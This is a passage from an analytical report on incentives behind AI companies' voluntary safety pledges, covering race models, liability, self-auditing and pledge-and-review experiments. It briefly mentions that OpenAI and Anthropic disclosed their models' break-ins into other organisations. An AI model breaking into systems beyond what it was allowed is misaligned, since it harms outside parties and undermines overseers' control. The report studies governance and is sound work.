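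In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. A voluntary pledge by all three to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

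Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. Suppose its audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power. The developers would respond by racing faster, so the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that developers would race at the assumed speed. The finding that competition for the prize drives the race therefore partly follows from that choice. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, competition for the prize explains on average 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. With a smaller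 prize, rivals might even speed up in response to a little restraint by one company. The general result, that one company's restraint does much less than a rule for all, is more reliable than the 27% figure.

The common rule is also the best one for the three developers. Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so even perfect coordination might not produce the pace the public wants.

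### When restraint needs no enforcement

Racing is avoidable in some models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

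The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the safe limit. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If the rate of disaster beyond the safe limit is constant and below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Above 1, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or keep a safe pace, because each does what it expects the other to do.

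A pledge without penalties could be useful in that middle range. Both firms prefer the safe pace, and neither gains by speeding up as long as the other would respond by racing. A public promise might help by persuading each firm that the other intends to hold back. This is perhaps the best theoretical case for pledges like the Accord, but the firms would have to promise something about speed.

Below 0.5, the firms are in much the same position as when a skipped measure costs them only 1. They earn more if both race than if both hold back, so coordination would not help. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also took social losses into account. If firms ignore those losses, a danger small enough for them to accept may still be far too large for the public.

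### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a choice about whether to pledge. Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves faster. If a disaster occurs, the developer that took the risks loses everything it gained. Developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

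In one model, some developers pledge and keep their word, some pledge and cheat, and others refuse to pledge. Some of those that keep their word also punish cheats by slowing them down, though this somewhat slows their own development. In another version of the model, an outside institution punishes the cheats. Developers that openly refuse to pledge are never punished.

Suppose a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast as one that takes them. Competition then produces too little safety when skipping precautions carries a risk of disaster between about 33% and 78%. In the lower part of that range, developers that keep their pledges and punish cheats become the most common type. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions are essential, but the Accord does not include any.

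Developers in the model also need a reason to pledge, since they could refuse without penalty. Those that pledge take precautions only when their opponent has pledged too, so a developer that refuses gains no head start. This is easy to arrange between two developers but harder among several, because a company releasing an AI model cannot take precautions against one rival while skipping them against another.

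Han and colleagues also warn against punishing everyone who skips precautions, because this would suppress risk-taking where it is beneficial. But they count only the developers' gains and losses. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, developers do better on average by skipping precautions, so in the model this is the best outcome for all. Few people outside the companies would agree if the chance of disaster were 30%. The case for letting companies refuse a pledge is much weaker when their accidents hurt other people.

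### A reputation shared by a whole industry

The two-firm example assumes that every firm suffers when one of them skips a measure. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains why this can happen. Outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they judge a whole industry by its worst accident. Regulators may also impose the same rule or charge on every firm. When the US government could not tell which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it made all chemical producers help pay for the clean-up.

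Barnett and King compare this shared reputation to a common pasture that each farmer is tempted to overgraze. They predict that one firm's error will hurt its rivals, and will hurt them more after a major crisis has made people suspicious. This gives firms a reason to set up a body that regulates them all. In the US chemical industry, they find that accidents at one firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less after the industry created such a body.

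The size of the shared loss depends on how well outsiders can distinguish between firms. If a company can convince people that its products are safer than a rival's, it has less reason to care about the rival's mistakes. Companies can also free ride, because those outside the scheme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Firms may still join despite this. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data from the chemical industry and found evidence that firms joined a self-regulation programme to maintain something that benefited them all. But a firm can join a programme without meeting all its requirements.

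A scheme that protects an industry's reputation might even make its members less careful. If a joint pledge reassures people so well that each skipped safety measure costs every firm 1 rather than 2, the firms no longer have a common interest in keeping the measure, even though the accidents still cost the public 8. Barnett and King note that researchers studying several self-regulation schemes had found benefits for firms but no evidence that the schemes limited harmful practices. This effect is one possible explanation for both findings.

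### Pledging just enough to forestall a law

Firms may also pledge because they fear legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see these cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign for stricter rules. If they do, both consumers and firms lobby the government. The firms then compete under whatever standard results.

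Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign to get it would cost 4. People would gain 6 by campaigning, so a pledge worth slightly more than 6 is enough to dissuade them. The firms avoid a stricter law, and people are slightly better off than if they had campaigned. But the pledge is worth almost 4 less than the law. This gap in content comes from the cost of campaigning and would exist even if the industry had only one firm.

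If organising cost 12, nobody would campaign and the firms would not need to promise anything. If it cost almost nothing, the firms would have to promise nearly as much as the law required, and might prefer to fight the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that public funding for consumer campaigns could backfire by making firms abandon voluntary measures. Their model suggests that AI companies could satisfy the public by promising rather little, since voters want stricter rules but rank AI low among the issues they care about.

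The result that people gain when a firm's promise persuades them to stop campaigning for a law depends on the promise being binding. Maxwell and colleagues give the example of a firm that binds itself by building cleaner methods into its production technology. A company can withdraw a safety pledge far more easily than it can undo such a change. It could promise 6, wait for the campaign to dissolve and then deliver 2. On this account, pledges should be strongest when a law seems likely and weaken once the threat has passed.

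The model also treats the people harmed by pollution as consumers who can lobby the government. But an American company that wants to forestall an American law does not need to satisfy Australians. Firms also have motives for voluntary restraint besides fear of legislation, including avoiding liability, preventing boycotts and encouraging strict standards that raise rivals' costs (Innes and Sam, 2008).

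### Whether a few firms can watch one another

Collective-action problems are usually easier to solve in small groups, and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. These companies follow each other's releases closely. If they also expect to compete for many years, the repeated version of the two-firm example gives some reason to think they could restrain themselves without a law.

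Releases, however, reveal only what a company has already finished. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can hide new models until they deploy them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts to race. In the middle range of danger, firms may still hold back if rivals would notice a speed-up after a short delay, but not after a long one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, track their progress from inside the company. The Accord's auditors could do something similar, but the Accord does not require companies to publish the results.

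In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, the opposite of what Fudenberg and Koh found. The teams in that model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate, so each has a reason to act safely while the other is watching. Letting firms respond to each other seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release new models several times a year, unless one company is about to gain a lead that the others can never close. Openness among American companies would still not reveal what developers in China were doing.

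### Competing to look safest

Competition might instead push companies towards safety, an idea often called a "race to the top". In the two-firm example, suppose customers prefer the safer firm, so that a firm that alone skips the measure loses 4 to its rival instead of taking 4. The accident cost is still the original 2. If its rival keeps the measure, a firm earns 7 by keeping it too and 4 by skipping it. If its rival skips the measure, the firm earns 9 by keeping it and 6 by skipping it, so keeping the measure is now the dominant strategy.

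Keeping the safety measure remains the dominant strategy when each skipped measure costs every firm only 1. The firms would earn 8 each if both skipped, but neither skips because it would lose customers. Competition therefore protects the public from an agreement between the firms to skip the measure.

The outcome depends heavily on whether customers can check a firm's conduct. If they can't, but still respond to its pledge, the firm has a strong incentive to promise a lot and little incentive to deliver. Pledges would then move closer to what the public wants, even as the gap between firms' conduct and what the public wants grew.

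Business customers are probably better than individuals at checking safety pledges, and they have money at stake. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms that build products on another company's AI model. In this setup, only the competing firms bear the costs of unsafe behaviour, but they are willing to pay the AI model's provider for extra safety training, which gives the provider a reason to invest in it. A bank might pay for a model that does not leak its clients' data, but it has much less reason to pay for one that will not help a stranger attack a hospital.

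A weaker argument for the race to the top is that safety becomes cheaper when companies share it. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that joint investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, so rules can be designed to make cooperation each developer's best choice. In the two-firm example, sharing costs would not be enough, because even if the measure became free when both firms kept it, each would earn 10 but could earn 12 by being the only one to skip it. Sharing would still make cooperation much easier to sustain when the firms interact repeatedly, because the discount factor would need to be only 1/3 instead of 5/6.

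### Antitrust law

Companies that want to restrain themselves jointly may run into antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree not to compete. Barnett and King write that in many industries antitrust law prevents central bodies from controlling and punishing their members, which leaves self-regulation without the sanctions that Han and colleagues consider essential. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver is consistent with this view.

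Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle to joint pledges than it sounds. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, rather than banning them outright. A shared method for testing models would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay them, since a delay also deprives customers of better products. The law may therefore interfere most with a joint promise on the pace of development, and least with promises that require little of companies.

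Whether an exemption would help the public depends on which version of the two-firm example is closer to the truth. If firms are in a race that none of them wants, an exemption could let them agree to end it. Maxwell and colleagues also favour letting firms coordinate, because firms that act together can forestall a law in more circumstances, and so cut pollution where they would otherwise have done nothing. But if customers reward safety and accidents cost the firms little, an exemption would let them agree to drop a safety measure that competition had forced them to keep.

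## Models of punishment that comes rarely and late

A firm with no rivals may still break a safety pledge if it expects to escape most of the consequences. Economists have mainly studied this problem through accident law, but the same reasoning applies to regulators' fines and lost customers.

### When a costly pledge pays

Suppose a firm has pledged to take a safety precaution every year, and cares only about its own profit. The precaution costs c a year and lowers the yearly probability of a serious failure by Δp. After a failure, there is a probability q that somebody traces it to the firm and punishes it, T years later. For each year of delay, the firm multiplies the loss by its discount factor, δ. The penalty is F, but the firm cannot lose more than its wealth, W, which here includes the value of its future business. The firm keeps the pledge only if

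c ≤ Δp × q × δ^T × min(F, W).

The right-hand side is the punishment the firm can expect to avoid by taking the precaution for a year. Harm to the public counts only if it raises the penalty.

The numbers in this example are invented. The precaution costs $100 million a year and lowers the risk of failure from 2% to 1%. A failure would do $50 billion of harm, and the firm would be legally liable for all of it but has only $20 billion to lose. Half of all failures lead to punishment, which comes five years later, and the discount factor is 0.85.

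The public gains 1% of $50 billion from the precaution, or $500 million a year, which is five times the cost. The firm gains 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.85^5 × $20 billion, or about $44 million, which is less than half the cost, so it breaks the pledge. The table shows how the firm's gain shrinks as each weakness in the punishment is added in turn.

| Punishment the firm expects | Yearly value of the precaution to the firm |
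|---|---|
| Full, certain and immediate | $500 million |
| The firm can lose only $20 billion | $200 million |
| Half of failures also go unpunished | $100 million |
| Punishment also takes five years | $44 million |

None of these weaknesses is extreme, but their effects multiply. If punishment were certain but still took five years, the firm would value the precaution at $89 million and still break its pledge. A firm with the full $50 billion to lose would value the precaution at $111 million and keep its pledge. Even a fairly patient firm, with a discount factor of 0.95, would value the precaution at only $77 million and break its pledge.

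A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment, but only if the firm can pay it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that scholars had treated injurers who escape detection and injurers who cannot pay as the same problem, and they propose to separate the two. In the example, a court could double the penalty to $100 billion to allow for failures that go unpunished, but this would make no difference to a firm with $20 billion.

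Punishment also has to depend on how careful the firm was. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that people harmed by an AI product will often sue the developer of the underlying model, however little it contributed to the harm. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue. If Anthropic would face the same lawsuit whether or not it took a precaution, the lawsuit gives it no reason to take the precaution, however large the damages.

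### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. An electric utility with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even if the plant is not worth the risk to society. The utility might also spend too little on running the plant safely.

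In Shavell's model, a party chooses an amount of care, x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, society does best when x + p(x)h is as low as possible. A risk-neutral party with assets y, smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It takes less care because each reduction in risk saves it less, and if its assets are low enough it takes no care at all.

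Whether this describes AI developers depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed new money from investors, who could have been scared off. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, had earlier described inability to pay as the industry's main problem but now concluded that other distortions matter more. That conclusion depends on the companies' finances in 2025 and on the $20 billion figure. A catastrophe costing several trillion dollars would exceed any developer's assets.

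Compulsory insurance is one remedy. Suppose the firm in the example has to buy $20 billion of cover from an insurer that can see whether it takes the precaution. If the insurer's discount factor is 0.95, taking the precaution would lower a fair yearly premium by about $77 million. The firm would still risk $20 billion of its own for harm beyond the cover, which makes the precaution worth another $44 million to it. The total benefit of about $121 million exceeds the precaution's $100 million cost, so the firm would keep its pledge.

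But insurance can also make matters worse. If the insurer cannot observe how careful a firm is, the premium does not depend on care, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares insurance with a rule that firms must own a certain amount before doing something dangerous. Such a rule gives firms more to lose, but may exclude some that would have been safe enough. Other remedies include making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries and threatening managers with prison, which deters them even when the company has no money left.

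### Punishing missing care

A regulator could instead fine the firm for skipping the precaution, whether or not an accident follows. Suppose inspectors detect a skipped precaution with probability 0.8 and the firm pays the fine after half a year. A fine of about $136 million, or $100 million ÷ (0.8 × 0.85^0.5), is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. A court that punished only harm would need to collect about $45 billion to achieve the same effect, which is more than twice what the firm has.

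The fine for skipping the precaution can be much smaller than a penalty for accidents because the firm risks the fine every time it skips the precaution. Skipping it for a year causes an extra accident only one time in a hundred, so the accident penalty has to be about a hundred times larger to deter the firm equally, even before allowing for delays in punishment and the chance that the firm escapes it.

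Shavell finds a similar but weaker advantage in the negligence rule, under which a party still pays only after an accident, and only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, it pays for any accident it causes. The precaution in the example cuts the firm's yearly chance of having to pay for an accident from 2% to 1% under strict liability, but to zero under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing. This doubles the precaution's value to the firm to $89 million, still slightly less than it costs.

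A fine for inadequate care and a negligence rule both require someone to decide what proper care is. Ball warns that if lawsuits drive AI governance, judges and juries with no particular expertise will probably write the first real standards. A regulator might do better, but it would depend heavily on the companies for information.

The effect of a fine also depends on whether it punishes a firm for failing to take care or for breaking a promise. If a regulator fined only firms that broke their pledges, a firm could avoid the fine by withdrawing its pledge or never making one. The gap in performance would shrink, but the gap in content might grow. To fine firms that promised nothing, the regulator would need a law requiring all firms to take the precaution.

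### Effort moves to what others can measure

Inspectors can check some kinds of care far more easily than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an agent with several tasks and limited attention. If the principal rewards one task more, the agent shifts attention to it from the others. Schools that pay teachers by test scores may get better scores but less curiosity and creative thinking. A factory that pays by the piece may produce more but wear out its machines.

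The best contract in their model can therefore be a flat wage, even when the principal could measure some of the work accurately. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes for the same attention.

In the example, suppose that $30 million of the $100 million pays for standard tests and documents that an inspector can check. The other $70 million pays experienced staff to look for dangers that nobody has thought of. A fine for skipping safety work might ensure that the company does the tests and paperwork without making it look for new dangers. The fine could even reduce that search, if the company moved its best people to the work that inspectors see.

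The same problem exists inside an AI company before any regulator gets involved. Managers can easily measure revenue, user numbers and a model's scores on ability tests, but not accidents that did not happen. If pay and promotion depend on the measurable results, staff have reason to put safety work second even when their managers sincerely want both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening the rewards for the measurable task or giving the two kinds of work to different people. The White House Accord's internal teams and outside auditors resemble the second remedy, since people who only check safety gain nothing by neglecting it for a product launch. Separating the work helps only if these people can make the company act on what they find.

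### What a clean record shows

When accidents are rare, the public can learn little about how careful a firm is from its accident record, so that record is a poor substitute for inspections. Suppose a careful firm has a 1% chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 2% chance, and an observer at first thinks a firm equally likely to be either. A year without an accident is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, times as likely if the firm is careful. Ten such years raise the odds that the firm is careful from even to only about 1.1 to 1.

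The observer needs about 227 failure-free years to reach odds of 10 to 1, because (0.99/0.98)^227 ≈ 10. Even a careful firm has about a 10% chance of going that long without a failure.

Observers could learn faster by pooling evidence from similar firms. Ten firms would provide the same evidence in about 23 years if the risk stayed constant. That is a poor assumption for AI, because each new model may bring different dangers. Near misses could provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. If careful firms had a near miss in 10% of years and careless firms in 20%, 20 years without one would be enough. But outsiders usually hear about a near miss only if the firm tells them.

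A record without disasters can also mislead managers. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero and underestimate dangers they cannot easily picture. Older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage such risks better. If managers at a young AI company believe the precaution lowers the risk by 0.2 points rather than 1, they will value it at $9 million instead of $44 million.

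### Rewards that wait for a clean record

An accident record can motivate care even if it reveals little about what a firm did. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) models an agent who runs a business that occasionally suffers a very large loss. The agent can make losses less likely through effort that nobody else can observe, but cannot pay for the damage. The paper's real-world example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, after which an investigating panel found that executives had not provided effective safety leadership.

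In the model, the agent takes care only if an accident would cost it at least the yearly gain from neglect divided by the yearly risk that neglect adds. If neglect saves $100 million a year and raises the yearly risk of an accident by one percentage point, an accident has to cost the agent at least $10 billion. This is the earlier condition for the case where punishment is certain and immediate, because everyone in the model sees a loss as soon as it happens and the principal can respond at once.

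The agent begins with no money, so the principal has to give it something to lose. Under the best contract, the agent receives pay only after a long enough period without losses, and a loss suspends the payments. The business may also expand only after a good record. If repeated losses leave the agent with too little to lose, the principal shrinks the business. Suppose the agent expects future pay worth $15 billion, and an accident takes away $10 billion. The remaining $5 billion is too little to deter neglect. The principal then halves the business, so that neglect saves only $50 million a year and the threat of losing $5 billion is enough to deter it.

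Under this contract, the agent takes care because it knows what an accident would cost it. The principal isn't trying to find out whether the agent was careful, so it doesn't need 227 years of evidence. But delaying the agent's pay is expensive, because the agent in Biais and colleagues' model is assumed to be more impatient than the principal and so values delayed pay less.

They suggest that the principal could be a financier, an insurer or society at large. The public has no such contract with AI developers. Customers pay as they use the product, and investors often reward growth years before anyone knows whether it was safe. A regulator could imitate part of the scheme by allowing a developer to train larger models only after a period without serious incidents, but this would give the developer a strong reason to hide them.

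### From the public to the engineer

So far the firm has been a single decision-maker with one discount factor. In reality, the public relies on regulators to restrain the company, shareholders own it, its directors appoint executives, and the executives manage the staff. Each party is an agent of the one before it and may discount the future more heavily.

Regulators can rarely prove that they prevented an accident, so they may get little credit for costly rules. They and the politicians who appoint them may also leave office before the danger arrives. Shareholders can sell before a failure. If buyers know that the company has neglected safety, the share price should fall, and the sellers will bear part of the cost. If the neglect is hidden, the sellers keep the gains from what the company saved on safety and pass the risk to the buyers.

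Executives may have shorter horizons still. John Downer, in a book on catastrophic technologies that Trout quotes, observes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and that companies must satisfy investors every quarter. He concludes that it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Suppose an executive has a 20% chance of leaving each year and stops caring about the company's losses after leaving. The executive's discount factor is then 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The precaution worth $500 million a year to the public and $44 million to the firm is worth only about $15 million in the executive's calculation. An engineer whose promotion depends on a launch date may look only a few months ahead.

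Some people in the chain are more patient. A founder may expect to run the company for decades, and a pension fund may hold its shares for as long. Companies can also give executives a reason to think further ahead by reclaiming bonuses after a later failure. Trout favours insurance partly because it turns a distant loss into a premium the company pays every year. However, insurers' staff may also be tempted to think short term, selling more policies now and leaving the claims to their successors.

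### Reasons not to find danger

Some pledges take effect only if the company itself discovers a problem. For example, a company might promise to delay any model it finds to be dangerous in testing. Such a pledge gives the company a reason not to find problems, and the company usually decides how hard to look.

Another invented firm can test a model for $5 million, with a one-in-five chance of finding a dangerous ability. If it finds one, a quick repair would cost $100 million and spare the firm $180 million in expected punishment. Without a pledge, the test is worth 0.2 × $80 million − $5 million, or $11 million, so the firm runs it. Now suppose the firm has pledged to delay any dangerous model until it has full safeguards, which would cost $300 million and spare the firm $220 million in expected punishment. The test now loses the firm 0.2 × $80 million + $5 million, or $21 million. If the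 pledge lets the firm choose its own tests, the firm skips this one and releases the model unrepaired, which leaves the public less safe than it would have been without the pledge.

Environmental law has a similar problem. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, recount how the Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the review.

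In their model, ordinary fines cannot give firms enough reason to look for hidden problems. Suppose a hidden problem does $10 million of harm. The authorities have a 50% chance of catching it if the firm has investigated, because the investigation leaves records, and a 10% chance if it has not. If the fine is $20 million, a firm that has investigated and leaves the problem unfixed expects to pay $10 million, the same as the harm, so it will fix the problem if doing so costs less than that. But a firm that never looks expects to pay only $2 million, so it has little to gain from finding a problem it can fix. If the problem is too expensive to fix, looking raises its expected fine by $8 million.

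Pfaff and Sanchirico propose higher fines for firms that did not look for problems. In this example, a $100 million fine for not looking would make the firm expect to pay the full $10 million either way. When a regulator cannot tell how hard a firm looked, it can use signs such as whether the firm reported the problem itself. From 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduced fines for firms that found, reported and promptly fixed their own violations. Discouraging self-inspection is costly because firms can inspect themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, as Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*.

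Rules on disclosure can have the same effect without any fine. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm discloses only good news. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell a firm with bad news from one that never tested. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm must reveal bad news and lose sales, so it tests less often. Customers may then know less than they would under voluntary disclosure. The problem disappears under strict liability, because customers receive compensation for any harm and don't need to know the risk.

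Regulators could require the tests as well as the results, but only if they know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier rider or for the durability of the cables. An AI developer that runs only the required tests might likewise miss a danger the rules do not cover.

Companies sometimes look for dangers despite the incentive not to. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, although those incidents involved other organisations and might have become public anyway. Companies also have a commercial reason to learn about many dangers, since a model that behaves unpredictably is hard to sell. The incentive not to look is strongest where a finding would delay a release and the danger is mainly to strangers.

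### Reputation, conscience and shared danger

Besides facing formal penalties, a firm may lose customers within days of a failure, long before a court reaches a verdict. In the main example, the firm would take the precaution if a failure immediately cost it about $7 billion in lost business, with its remaining $13 billion still exposed to a later penalty. A loss of that size is plausible if the victims are customers but, as Trout also argues, much less so if they are strangers.

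Fear of bankruptcy can make a firm take too much care or too little. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also lose their future profits if the firm fails. A firm that mainly fears a huge liability may take more care than is best for society. One that mainly fears running out of money through poor sales takes too little, because spending on safety makes that more likely. A start-up that loses money every year and depends on rapid growth is probably the second kind of firm.

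Staff can also punish a company, and they see much that outsiders cannot. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave. The threat was fast and credible, unlike much legal punishment. But the employees were defending their chief executive against the board, so the episode shows that they had power, not that they would use it to enforce a safety pledge. Employees who own shares may also lose money if a release is late. Investors are in a similar position and are likely to press for care mainly when they expect a failure to cost them more than a delay.

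A more basic objection is that managers may care about other people. If the firm's managers weighted each dollar of harm to the public at only 12 cents, the precaution would be worth $60 million more to them, and the firm would keep its pledge. The prediction that firms will neglect safety therefore depends on managers being almost indifferent to the public, or on investors and rivals preventing them from acting on their concern.

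Sincerely concerned leaders are not always cautious, however. Trout notes that the heads of leading AI companies describe developing AGI as decisive for humanity's future. A leader who believes this, and thinks a less careful rival would otherwise develop it first, may skip a precaution with a clear conscience. The public might disagree with that judgement, and cannot easily tell whether it is sincere or an excuse.

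Some catastrophes would hit the decision-makers themselves, immediately and without a court. Trout cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and Altman's warning that the worst case is "lights out". Anyone who believes this has a strong selfish reason to be careful. Yet executives, like firms, cannot lose more than everything they have. A selfish executive would weigh the risk to their own life against the possible rewards, and ignore the risk to billions of other people. The executive may also expect rivals to create the same danger anyway, as in the models of AI races. Many serious failures would not affect the executives at all, including most that would do $50 billion of harm to people elsewhere.

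## Laboratory experiments on pledges and punishment

Models of races and penalties usually assume that people calculate correctly and care mainly about their own gain. Experimenters can test these assumptions by having people play for real money and changing one rule at a time. Most players are students who earn a few tens of dollars at most, so the results are a better guide to which rules matter than to how much they would matter to a large company.

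### Promises under review

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game modelled on the Paris climate agreement. Each member of a group of five received 20 poker chips, five worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, to keep or to contribute. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Every chip beyond the fiftieth cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100 chips.

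Each €1 chip given beyond the fiftieth was worth €2.25 to the group but only €0.45 to the player who gave it. Selfish players would therefore keep all their chips and finish with €14.50 each, whereas they would finish with €24 each if everyone gave everything. This is the same collective-action problem as in the two-firm example, except that players could not take customers from each other.

The players first chose a group target, then pledged individual amounts, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone saw what everyone else did. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades had no effect on earnings.

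Across all versions, groups pledged about 85 chips on average and gave far fewer. Without grades, they faced an 84% chance of the loss, which corresponds to contributions of about 58 chips. Grading at the end raised contributions by 19% and cut the chance of loss to 62%, but the difference could be luck (p = 0.11). Grading at either earlier point did not significantly change contributions. Pledges were higher in all three versions with grades, though the evidence for some of these increases was weak. If companies respond the same way, public scrutiny will improve their pledges more than their conduct.

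The grades also give some evidence that people punish a broken promise more than a modest one. Each extra chip pledged improved a player's grade by a third of a point when players graded pledges before anyone had contributed. When they graded at the end, each extra chip pledged worsened the grade by 0.16 points for the same contribution. By that estimate, a player who promised 20 chips and gave 10 would get a grade about 1.6 points worse than one who promised and gave 10.

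A company that expects to be judged harshly for broken promises has another reason to promise less. It can also win praise at a signing ceremony before anyone can check its conduct. But the graders in Magdeburg were fellow players who had lost money through the broken promises, and they gave up nothing by giving a bad grade. Customers who would have to give up a useful product may be more forgiving.

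In the final review, players graded themselves more favorably than the others graded them, with an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6 (lower is better). Even a company that reports honestly on its own compliance may therefore overrate it.

A few uncooperative players greatly reduced what their groups gave. Six groups gave 50 chips or fewer, after pledging about 75 on average, and most of these groups included at least one player who gave almost nothing in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had only one such player between them. Barrett and Dannenberg found that other players responded to free riders by giving less in the second stage. This supports part of the competition explanation, since people willing to contribute held back once they saw that others were not.

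### Knowing where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg ran a similar game earlier in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew the exact threshold, meaning the total contribution needed to avoid disaster, they almost always reached it. They also coped well with uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be, but uncertainty about the threshold was much more harmful. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which sums up this and later experiments, coordination collapses and disaster becomes almost certain when the threshold is uncertain, although groups still do better than when there is no threshold at all. Groups also give roughly what they pledged when the threshold is known, but less than they pledged when it is uncertain.

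In the 2016 game, the number of chips needed to avert the loss could lie anywhere between 50 and 100, so another €1 chip reduced a player's own expected loss by only €0.40. If the players had known that 75 chips were needed, and the other four had given 60, the fifth could have supplied the last 15 for €10.50 and saved €20, so even a selfish player would have paid. If the range had been 20 chips wide instead of 50, a €1 chip would have reduced the player's expected loss by €1, and with the €0.05 return it would have been just worth giving.

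With these payoffs, players therefore have a selfish reason to contribute only if the range is below about 21 chips and they expect the others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around that value.

AI developers are probably far too uncertain about the danger threshold to cooperate, because nobody knows how capable a model can become before weak safeguards lead to catastrophe. A pledge with a precise limit would help only if the companies believed that the danger began there. Environment for Development's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* suggests that climate negotiators wanted scientists to determine the threshold because one set by politicians would not have been credible. A limit that AI companies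 negotiated among themselves would have the same weakness.

### Punishment that costs the punisher

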